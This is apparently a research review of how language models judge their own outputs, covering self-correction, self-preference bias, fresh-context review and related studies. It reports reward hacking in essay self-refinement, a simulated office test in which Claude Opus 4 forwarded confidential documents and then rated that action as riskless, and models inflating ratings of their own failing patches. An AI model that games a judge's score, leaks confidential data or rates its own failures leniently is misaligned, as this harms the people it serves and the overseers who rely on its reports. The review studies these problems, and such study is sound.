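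These small gains understate how well the stronger models judge, because a choice matters only when some candidates are right and others are wrong. Suppose all the candidates are right on 80 of 100 questions, all are wrong on 10, and half are right on the last 10. A random pick gets 85 questions right on average, and a perfect judge gets 90. A judge that chooses correctly on 7 of the 10 mixed questions gets 87, a gain of only two points. Jiang and colleagues deliberately kept the candidates close to what each model would most likely write, which leaves few mixed questions.

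A further experiment suggests that the models found choosing hard because their own mistakes were plausible. The researchers replaced the wrong trivia candidates with correct answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided the wrong maths answers by 100. With these cruder errors, choosing beat random picking by a wide margin on trivia and improved on maths too. The same gap between crude and plausible errors limits Kalai's theorem, which covers the detection of random errors.

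### Tests from 2026

On a trivia test, a model may misjudge an answer because it judges poorly or because it doesn't know the fact. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, removed the second cause by supplying a passage that contained all the information needed. Two models answered questions about the passage and then judged their own answers. On three of four benchmarks, they were more accurate at answering than at judging. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require the model to combine several facts.

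The models seem to have done little checking when they judged answers. Attention measures how much each part of the text feeds into a model's computation. The models' attention to the passage was three to five times lower during judging than during answering, and they barely attended to the answer they were judging. Further training didn't remove the imbalance. Training on answering made the models accept too many answers, and training on judging made them worse at answering.

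However, a judge can be useful even if it is less accurate than the writer. Suppose the careful judge from the earlier table accepted one fewer right answer. Its verdicts would then be right 89% of the time, less often than the writer's answers, but 80 of the 81 answers it accepted would be right.

*LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a more favourable result on reading comprehension, with the same model both answering and judging. The judge outperformed exact-match scoring, which marks an answer by whether its wording matches a reference answer, and showed no tendency to favour its own text (self-preference). But the study used the judge to replace a crude marking scheme, and improving on that is much easier than outperforming the writer.

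In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026), a study of conversational language, many models were better at judging text than at writing it. In one task, 14 models had to complete German sentences with the right small word, such as "the" rather than "a" before "sun", and also judge finished sentences. Qwen-3-14B wrote the right word 42% of the time but judged 98% of the sentences correctly, and GPT-4o scored 67% and 92%. Two of the newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were worse at judging. They always wrote the right word but judged only 86% and 82% of the sentences correctly.

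Two things weaken the study's most dramatic result. When a question rested on a false assumption, Mistral-7B rejected the assumption in only 2% of its replies, but it was right 33% of the time when labelling replies as accepting the assumption, rejecting it or being unclear. Guessing at random among the three labels would score the same. The judging prompt also stated the false assumption, which the model had to notice unaided when answering.

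In a third task, on logical deduction, GPT-5 scored 100% at both answering and judging, while GPT-4.1 completed 69% of the conclusions correctly but judged only 41% correctly, worse than a coin toss. The prompts for judging deductions asked for a bare true or false, so the models had little chance to work through each deduction. The models also mostly judged sentences written by the researchers or by other models, so this is a comparison of two skills and not strictly a test of self-evaluation.

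Answering and judging are only loosely connected skills. GPT-4o wrote the right small word for 64% of the items it judged correctly and for all the items it judged wrongly. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between the two skills across 11 models and 21 tasks. It proposes showing the judge its own answer to the question as a reference, but in self-evaluation this adds nothing if the model gives the same wrong answer twice.

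### Recognising a fault and repairing it

Jang's multiplication example showed that a model can notice an error without being able to correct it. A model can also correct an error after misidentifying it, as in an example from Huang and colleagues. A host invites 16 guests, a quarter of whom won't come, and so needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at \$2 each. GPT-3.5 subtracted the missing quarter twice and answered \$18. When asked to find problems with its answer, it identified the figure of 0.75 bags per guest as the error, although the question had stated that figure. It then subtracted the quarter only once and reached the correct answer, \$24.

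Kamoi and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to self-correction is recognising errors, since models can improve their answers when they receive reliable feedback. The experiment with the answer key supports this only in part. GPT-3.5 got 24.1% of the maths problems wrong at first, and sending back only those answers raised its score by 8.4 points. The model thus corrected only about a third of its wrong answers, even though the answer key had identified all of them.

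The key showed only that an answer was wrong, not where. In *SELF-REFINE*, Madaan and colleagues tested how much the location matters by replacing the model's detailed critique with the words "something is wrong". For making programs faster, almost the whole benefit disappeared. The model optimised 10.4% of programs with the vague message, 15.6% with the full critique and 9.7% with no revision. For rewriting reviews, the preference rate fell only from 85% to 73%, so much of the gain there came from simply trying again.

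Revision also carries a risk that filtering does not, because it can spoil right answers. If $\theta$ is the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils, revision raises accuracy only if

$$(1-\theta)\,r > \theta\,s$$

GPT-3.5 got 75.9% of the maths answers right, so changing 1% of its right answers to wrong ones cancels out the gain from correcting about 3% of its wrong ones. GPT-4 got 95.5% right, so changing 1% of its right answers cancels out the gain from correcting 21% of its wrong ones. False alarms therefore do more harm when a model already answers well, which helps to explain why even GPT-4 lost accuracy.

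A judge that filters answers well can still lower accuracy if the model revises every answer the judge rejects. The careful judge, for example, rejects 9 right answers along with 9 wrong ones. If the model rewrites all 18, fixing 4 of the wrong ones and spoiling 5 of the right ones, its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89%.

### When the judge's score becomes the target

When a text is revised repeatedly, each round keeps the changes that raise the judge's score, including those that raise it for a bad reason. If the writer and the judge share a misconception about what makes a text good, the score can rise while the text gets no better, which researchers call reward hacking.

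Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed reward hacking in essay editing. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, a model scored the essay from 1 to 10 against written criteria, commented on it, and then rewrote it. Three human readers scored each version against the same criteria, and nobody read two versions from the same series of revisions.

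GPT-3.5's scores started close to the human scores and then climbed well above them, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for its later essays rose too. When GPT-3.5 judged each essay without the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the human ones.

The human readers agreed with GPT-3.5 that the essays kept improving, but only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, they saw the essays level off after the first round or get worse towards the end. The study covered one task and two models that are now old, so it can't establish how common the problem is, but it suggests that trying to raise a judge's score is safer when the criterion has fairly fixed rules.

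An automatic measure can mislead in the same way. When Jiang and colleagues reran the *SELF-REFINE* task of writing with given words, the model often ignored the critique and only made the passage longer, but the automatic score still rose. Across five of the tasks, models asked to compare a revision with the previous version preferred the revision only 46.5% to 58.7% of the time.

### Which tasks favour the judge

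Judging has the clearest advantage over answering when the answer splits into parts that the model can check separately. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of naming politicians born in New York. When answering, the model has to recall people who fit, and it may include a well-known politician who works in New York but was born elsewhere. When judging, it can treat each person's birthplace as a separate question, which it may answer correctly even for a name it wrongly included.

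It also has an advantage when a short procedure can show whether an answer is correct. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Finding a solution can take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation.

A model can also judge better than it writes when its writing habits lead it into mistakes. The models that Sieker and Zarrieß tested tended to write "a" even where the context called for "the", but most of them recognised the mistake in a finished sentence. Where "a" was correct, most wrote it without trouble, and judging had little advantage over writing. Jang's rhyming poem looks like a similar case.

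The advantage shrinks when checking an answer means solving the problem again. A model judging a short answer about a passage must find the same sentence that the writer needed, and it has little basis for its judgment if it skips this step. MuSiQue may be an exception because the judge can work backwards through the facts from a proposed answer, though nobody has tested this explanation. School maths has fewer such shortcuts because a wrong solution often looks reasonable until someone redoes the incorrect step.

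For tasks like these, outside feedback is more dependable than having the same model check its own answer. When a program fails its tests, the model gets new information, and the error message often points to the faulty line. Kamoi and colleagues found broad agreement that models can improve their answers with such feedback.

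## Experiments on what the judge remembers and what it is told about authorship

A model uses the same weights in a later turn of a conversation as in a fresh call, so if its verdicts on the same text differ by more than chance, the difference must come from the context. Researchers have used this to test whether a model judges its own text differently when it can see the earlier conversation, or when it is told who wrote the text.

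### Claims that a model makes and then rejects

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third of the questions asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 was right 17% of the time and ChatGPT 40%. In one answer, GPT-4 stated that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

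Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim out of each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new session. For example, they asked whether 13 divides 9,677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. The researchers use the term "snowballing" for when a model supports a wrong answer with false claims that it can reject when asked about them separately. Testing whether a number is prime takes many steps, but the model has to produce the first word of its answer in one step. Once "No" is in the context, the most likely continuation is an explanation of why the number isn't prime, which has to be false because the number is prime.

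The new session removed the first answer, but it also replaced a hard question with a much easier one, since dividing by 13 takes less work than testing whether a number is prime. Because the claims were all false, the two figures are true-negative rates, with no true-positive rate to compare them with. The models could also avoid most of these mistakes without a new session. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question eliminated errors on the senators and reduced them to 10% or less on the primes and 30% or less on the flights.

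*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) came closer to changing only the context. In its method, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check the draft, answers those questions and then revises the draft. For a list of politicians born in New York, as in Kamoi's example, a checking question might be "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" In one version, the model answered the checking questions with the draft still in its context. In two others, it saw only the questions, either all together or one at a time. For Llama 65B, an older model, the table shows the percentage of names in the final lists that were correct.

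| How the model answered the checking questions | People by profession and birthplace | Members of Wikipedia categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checking | 17 | 12 |
| With the draft in view | 29 | 15 |
| Without the draft, all together | 36 | 21 |
| Without the draft, one at a time | 32 | 22 |

Hiding the draft helped on both kinds of list, but on the first, most of the improvement came from asking small questions, which raised the figure by 12 points even with the draft in view. The lists also got shorter. On the first task, the best version reduced the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. On a third task, questions with several short answers, hiding the draft barely mattered. A score that combines precision and completeness rose from 0.39 to 0.46 with the draft in view and to 0.48 with it hidden.

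### Reviewing finished work in a fresh session

These methods check one fact at a time, but a developer often wants a review of a whole program or document. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of work: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece then had five errors planted in it, such as counting Saturdays as business days. The same model reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

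In the table, precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. All figures are percentages.

| Condition | What the reviewer had in its context | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh session | The finished work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
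| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the task | The finished work and the original prompt | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but it did not reliably beat a single same-session review. The paper's first version reported an advantage over all three alternatives. Song later found that 92% of the findings recorded for one run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Nobody could confirm that the model had produced these findings, so Song excluded that run. The advantage over a single review was then no longer statistically significant, and the advantage over the fresh session that was given the task became borderline. The fresh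 session also came first in only one of the three runs.

Even the remaining result has more than one explanation. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English. Claude may review better in English, but the program that matched findings to errors used Korean descriptions of the errors, which would have favoured the Korean reviews. Song also didn't track which errors each pass found. If the second review tended not to repeat what the first had reported, it would score badly even if the model judged just as well.

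### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Claude wrote Song's 30 pieces but probably would not have made the planted mistakes. Planted errors can show whether the context keeps a model from using what it knows. They show much less about errors a model makes because it doesn't know something, since the person who plants an error doesn't share the model's gaps in knowledge.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used planted errors to measure the effect of context. Tsui asked a model for the sum of 1 and 1 and planted the sentence "The answer is 3." In one condition, the sentence stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model could continue from there. It simply stopped. In the other, the same sentence was part of the user's message, and the model replied that the answer is 2. Tsui ran this comparison on 14 models without built-in reasoning, using trivial questions, school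 maths and harder maths, and defined the blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

where $A$ is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite the planted error. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%.

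The two conditions differ in more than authorship. A user's message calls for a response, whereas nobody has asked the model to check a reply it is still writing. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences and limits the claim to the text's role in the conversation. The blind spot therefore measures how rarely models correct themselves unprompted. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average.

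Tsui traces the habit to training data. In five common datasets for training chat models, the median example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". Tsui also examined three datasets from reasoning models, and in two of them the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. After further training on 5,306 reasoning examples, the blind spot of a small Llama model fell by 76%. Models trained to reason before answering had a small blind spot or none, so the 64.5% figure gives little information about most current models.

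Tsui also tested models on real errors that they had made and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have caught those the first time, but the rest may come from gaps in knowledge. A blind spot of 64.5% on planted errors therefore doesn't mean that a fresh call would catch two-thirds of a model's real errors.

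Differences in setup may explain why this result seems to conflict with Zhang's experiment, in which GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims. Zhang's questions pushed the models to answer before they could reason, and the researchers then asked directly about the one false claim. Tsui's models received the faulty answer and had to find the problem themselves. A fresh call probably helps most when the model erred by committing to an answer too early and the developer knows which claim to check.

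### The same text as an earlier turn or in a new context

The easiest way to get a self-evaluation is to ask a follow-up question in the same chat, as Jang did with the poem. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how much this biases the evaluation. They had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. Tests that came with the problems showed which patches worked.

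The models rated their patches in three settings. In the first, a model wrote the patch and rated it in the same reply. In the second, the patch was the model's previous message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, a user presented the same patch in a new context, with the problem it was meant to solve, and didn't say who wrote it.

The researchers summarised the ratings with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 in the new context, 0.92 when the patch was its previous message, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply. It rated its own patches more generously in the chat, and the ratings of failing patches rose the most. A developer could have corrected for an equal rise in all the ratings by using a higher cut-off, but the larger rise for failing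 patches made them harder to tell apart from working ones.

The format of the conversation doesn't fully explain this. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, presented as if Claude had written them, it still scored 0.99. Across pairs of models, the inflation was largest when the writer and the judge were the same model. Khullar and colleagues infer that a model somehow recognises its own work, and that this recognition and the format of the conversation act together. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it gave ratings did not consistently reduce the bias.

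Some individual ratings changed greatly. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes forwarded confidential documents to outsiders. It could rate this action 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 in the conversation where it had taken the action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

The bias does not appear in every task. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four models write to instructions that a program can check, such as using only capital letters. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction and found an edit for each that fixed the fault, according to the program. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model did so in a new one. The original models rejected 15.3% of the edits and the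 other models rejected 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is weaker evidence against the bias than it looks. The fresh judge came from a different model family, so the weights changed along with the context. The writers' rejection rates were all close to 15%, while those of the fresh judges ranged from 9% to 44% depending on whose drafts they judged. With so few drafts, the experiment could also have missed a difference of up to about 13 points. The task was also easier than rating a patch, because a proposed edit already identifies the fault. A model that overrates its own draft might still accept a correction it is shown.

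### Telling the judge who wrote the text

A developer can also tell the judge who wrote a text. On its own, this had little effect in the experiments with patches. When Khullar and colleagues presented faulty patches in a new context and varied only the stated author, a model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. In a pilot study, Guey and Bougault had two models judge edits to the same drafts, which were described either as "a draft you wrote" or as another model's. The models accepted 44.3% of the good edits under the first description and 43.5% under the second.

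Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a clearer effect with a task that has no right answer. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Because the sentences were already written, the choices did not reveal a model's prose style. The same models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

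The researchers paired one of the judge's own sets with one of another model's, choosing sets that the judge had scored almost equally when no author was named. The judge then rated each set twice, once with the label "your own selection" and once with "another language model". Ratings were 0.43 points higher on average with the first label, and it made no difference whether the label was true. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges gave higher ratings to sets labelled as their own and lower ratings to sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings for the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for the "other" label.

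These results are more consistent than they seem. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of a ten-point scale. The effect was even smaller when Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with full research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10 and lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1. Labels can bias a judge, but the shifts are modest and don't always favour the supposed author.

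Authorship can also affect how far a model trusts an argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the same questions in a fresh session. Whenever it was right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong option and asked again. Half the time they presented the argument anonymously, and otherwise they added a note that the model had produced it in an earlier session when asked the same question.

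| Model | Gave up a correct answer, anonymous argument | Gave up a correct answer, argument labelled as its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

All seven models gave up more correct answers with the note, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The note was misleading, because the models had argued for the wrong option only on instruction. The experiment had no matching note that credited the argument to another model or a person, so naming any source might have had the same effect. The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning. Even without the note, the arguments overturned many correct answers, which is a reason to be careful about showing a judge the reasoning behind the text it is judging.

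### Leniency after an unrelated repair

Context can affect a judge's verdict even when it is unrelated to the text being judged. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) reports that models judge more leniently after checking and repairing other solutions. Sina covered the research in August 2026 under the headline *让AI"改完自己的作业"之后，它审查别人时会变得更宽容* (2026), which means roughly "After AI corrects its own homework, it reviews others more leniently". The headline is slightly wrong, because the models had checked and repaired solutions to maths problems from a public dataset rather than their own work.

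Each of three models then checked a solution to a different problem, with the finished repair still in its context. Human experts had confirmed that the new solutions were correct, so any error the model reported was a false alarm. For comparison, each model also checked the same solutions after an equally long exchange about something else. The researchers tried five wordings of the instructions with each model. In all 15 combinations, the earlier repair lowered the false-alarm rate, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points.

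A judge can raise fewer false alarms because it has become better at telling right from wrong or because it has become more reluctant to report errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two:

$$d' = z(\text{TNR}) - z(1-\text{TPR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{TNR}) + z(1-\text{TPR})\right]$$

Here $1-\text{TPR}$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means the judge is better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a higher $c$ means it needs more evidence before it reports an error.

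With no earlier exchange in its context, Ministral-3-14B caught 96.9% of wrong solutions and raised false alarms on 69.1% of correct ones. After a repair, the figures were 95.7% and 62.6%. $d'$ barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.40, while $c$ rose from −1.18 to −1.02. The rise in $c$ was statistically reliable in 13 of the 15 combinations. The change in $d'$ was not reliable in any of them, although the test for $d'$ was only half as sensitive.

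The leniency mostly helped these judges. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and found that 82% were plainly wrong. The average of TPR and TNR rose in all 15 combinations, though reliably in only six. The leniency helped less when the two Qwen models in the study could reason before answering. With reasoning, their false-alarm rates were only about 6%, a repair lowered them by just over one point, and the average of TPR and TNR did not reliably improve. A judge that already misses many errors would presumably get worse if it became more lenient.

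The effect may not hold for all models. In one of two Gemma models, an earlier repair slightly increased false alarms. The researchers had set both models aside because their false-alarm rates hardly changed when they were told to be strict or lenient. Crediting the repair to another model made almost no difference to the Qwen models, so their leniency doesn't seem to depend on authorship.

### What a fresh call removes and what it loses

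A fresh call removes the model's earlier answer, anything it wrote to defend that answer, and unrelated work from earlier in the session, such as a previous repair. It can also remove the signs of who wrote the text, if the developer presents the text neutrally and doesn't mention its author. Some bias can remain, since a judge may still favour text that resembles its own.

Khullar's ratings are the best evidence for using a fresh call. With the model and the patch unchanged, the model separated good patches from bad ones more accurately in a new context. Pan's essay experiment also supports this, since GPT-3.5's scores stayed closer to human scores when it judged without the earlier exchange. Song's experiment supports a narrower rule, that someone who has already had one review in a session should get the second one outside that session.

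A fresh call loses any context that the developer doesn't copy into it. If Jang had pasted GPT-4's rhyming poem into a new chat and asked whether it was any good, the model could not have known that the poem wasn't supposed to rhyme. Song's reviewers may have had a similar problem. Given only the finished work, they caught 13% of the errors that concerned how the work would be used, compared with 18% for a single review in the original session. Song didn't test whether this difference was more than chance, and adding the original prompt to a fresh session lowered the share caught to 9%. Khullar's fresh judges were shown the problem that the patch was meant to solve, and they did very well. Including the task therefore seems sensible wherever the verdict depends on it, even though Song's results don't show a benefit.

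Whether to show the judge the writer's reasoning is harder to decide. The reasoning may explain a choice that looks like a mistake, or show where a calculation went wrong. It may also persuade the judge of something false, as the arguments in *Who Flips?* did. None of these experiments gave a fresh judge the same text with and without the writer's real reasoning, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

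The people who build the service decide whether a model keeps that reasoning between requests. A test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much this choice can matter. ARC Prize ran the model on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. It used two harnesses, which are programs that pass information between the model and the game. One carried over only the notes that the model chose to write. The other kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations to fit in the context.

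ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with notes only and 99.9% with the second harness. Those runs used different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at the highest setting, and 17.5% and 98.0% at a low one. The second harness changed two things at once, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from the hidden reasoning and how much from the condensed history. They also don't show that the model can read its own earlier activations, which would require measurements inside the model.

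The games also test acting rather than judging. Remembering the rules it has worked out helps a player on its next move, but a judge that remembers why the writer thought an answer was right may simply find it convincing again.

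## Experiments in which the judge is not told that the text is its own

A model that judges its own text in a new call, without being told who wrote it, still uses the same weights that produced the text. It could therefore miss its own mistakes, because it still has the same false information, or prefer its own text, because the wording is familiar. Researchers have found signs of both effects but disagree about how large they are and whether models recognise their own text at all.

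### Wrong answers about medical images

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models that can read images answer questions about medical images, such as which side of the body a finding is on. They collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one in a fresh context, without saying which model had written it. Since every answer was wrong, each acceptance was a mistake.

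None of the six models was a good judge. When they checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. The average of their true-positive and true-negative rates (TPR and TNR) was about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers report the difference between a model's own errors and other models' errors as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A judge that accepts 50% of wrong answers has odds of 1, and a judge that accepts 70% has odds of about 2.3 (0.7 ÷ 0.3), so the odds ratio between them is 2.3. The ratio of the two percentages is only 1.4.

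A high acceptance rate for a model's own errors could have two uninteresting causes. The model may accept most errors, whoever made them, or it may make errors that convince every judge. Jin and colleagues separated these causes with a statistical model that, in simplified form, is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = v_j + g_i + s_j\,[i=j]$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that judge $j$ accepts a wrong answer by writer $i$, $v_j$ is the judge's general leniency, and $g_i$ is how convincing the writer's errors are. The term $s_j$ counts only when the judge and the writer are the same model, and the odds ratio is $e^{s_j}$. The full version also allows for differences between datasets, questions and individual answers.

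Suppose model A accepts 70% of its own wrong answers and 50% of model B's. If B also accepts 70% of A's and 50% of its own, A's wrong answers are more convincing, and neither model favours itself. If B instead accepts 50% of A's and 70% of its own, each model is more lenient towards its own wrong answers, and the odds ratio is about 2.3.

All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than another writer's. The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into a percentage, assuming for illustration that the model accepts half of such errors from another writer.

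| Judge | Odds ratio | Own errors accepted, if 50% of others' |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 90% |

In a second sample, half right and half wrong answers, the models also accepted their own right answers 5 to 14 percentage points more often than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the difference was 6 to 36 points. The preference was on average 7.1 points greater for wrong answers, but much of this came from Gemma-4, and without it the average would be 3.3 points. The evidence that models favour their own answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that this preference is greater for wrong answers.

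Much of the effect probably comes from the model repeating its mistake. When the researchers hid a wrong answer and asked the model the question again, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. A judge that checks an answer by solving the problem again will usually approve its own error, like the simulated judges in Kim's work on correlated errors. A reader made the same argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in a comment on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, comparing two calls to one model to "two sittings of the same human".

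Jin and colleagues then tried a narrower check. The model first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival answer. A fresh call looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and another call decides which answer the observation supports. This raised the average of the true positive and true negative rates from 55.5% to 61.2%. The share of wrong answers that the models accepted fell by about 33 percentage points, but the share of right answers they accepted also fell, by about 22 points.

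### Recognition or familiar wording

In experiments with news summaries, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked models' preference for their own text to their ability to recognise it. If recognition causes the preference, hiding the author's name won't remove the preference, because the judge can still recognise its own text.

A rival account needs no recognition. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

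$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model because the model wrote it by choosing likely tokens. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it. Żatuchin (2026) points out in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* that this would make self-preference a special case of a preference for familiar text.

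Judges also favour text from closely related models, as we would expect if familiarity is the cause. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never let a judge score its own output. By Żatuchin's account, judges still gave models from their own family a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 points. Related models have different weights, so this lift can't come from a model recognising itself, although it might come from recognising a family style.

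Removing the style should then remove much of the preference. Żatuchin cites a 2025 experiment in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Chae and colleagues' sets of story ingredients had no prose style, and self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had chosen a set. After adjusting for the quality of each selection and the severity of each judge, the researchers found a small effect in the opposite direction.

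Żatuchin also cites two studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Recognition may still contribute in some models, but familiarity explains more of the evidence, including the preference for related models.

### Deserved and undeserved votes

A model that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own. Early experiments often measured only how often a judge chose its own text, which made models that wrote better answers look biased. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths, programming and multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is known. They found that strong judges' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, because those answers were right.

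Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out the arithmetic. If $\text{Acc}$ is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better than its rival's,

$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\cdot U - \text{Acc}\cdot(1-D)$$

where $U$ is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and $D$ is how often it does so when its answer is better. Suppose a model's answer is better on 80 of 100 questions. The model votes for its own answer on 72 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20. It has voted for itself 82 times when it deserved 80, so the overall bias is only two points. The figure hides 10 undeserved votes, because the judge also failed to recognise 8 of its better answers.

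Even the undeserved votes may have nothing to do with authorship. A model that got a question wrong may not know enough to judge answers to it, so it may end up guessing. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues kept the judge, the question and the better rival answer the same, but replaced the judge's losing answer with a losing answer from another model. They then measured

$$\Delta = P(\text{votes for own losing answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's losing answer})$$

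If the judge is only guessing, $\Delta$ should be near zero. The researchers reran four earlier experiments in this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the comparison removed 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method had measured. In 44% of the tests, the judges showed no bias or favoured the other model's answer. The news-summary results reversed, with GPT-4 voting for its own worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than for other models' worse summaries.

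The remaining 10.4% is spread unevenly. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the largest Qwen2.5 model voted for its own wrong answers 19.3 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 23.3 points. Under the original method, their measured preferences were 62.0% and 65.4%.

The replacement answers were like the judge's only in that they had lost to the same rival. A strong model's wrong answer may be better argued than a weak model's, and a judge's preference for the better argument would then look like self-preference. The researchers found similar results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer, or only models of similar overall accuracy, though these results were noisier. The comparison could also hide some bias, because if the other model belonged to the judge's family, a preference for the family's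 style would raise both probabilities and cancel out.

The 89.6% figure is also less reassuring for self-evaluation than for fairness between models. Someone comparing two companies' models wants to know whether the judge favours one of them, but a developer who uses a model to filter its own answers needs it to reject the wrong ones. If the model accepts half of the wrong answers, it is no more useful as a filter when the cause is guessing than when it is bias.

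### Comparing answers of equal quality

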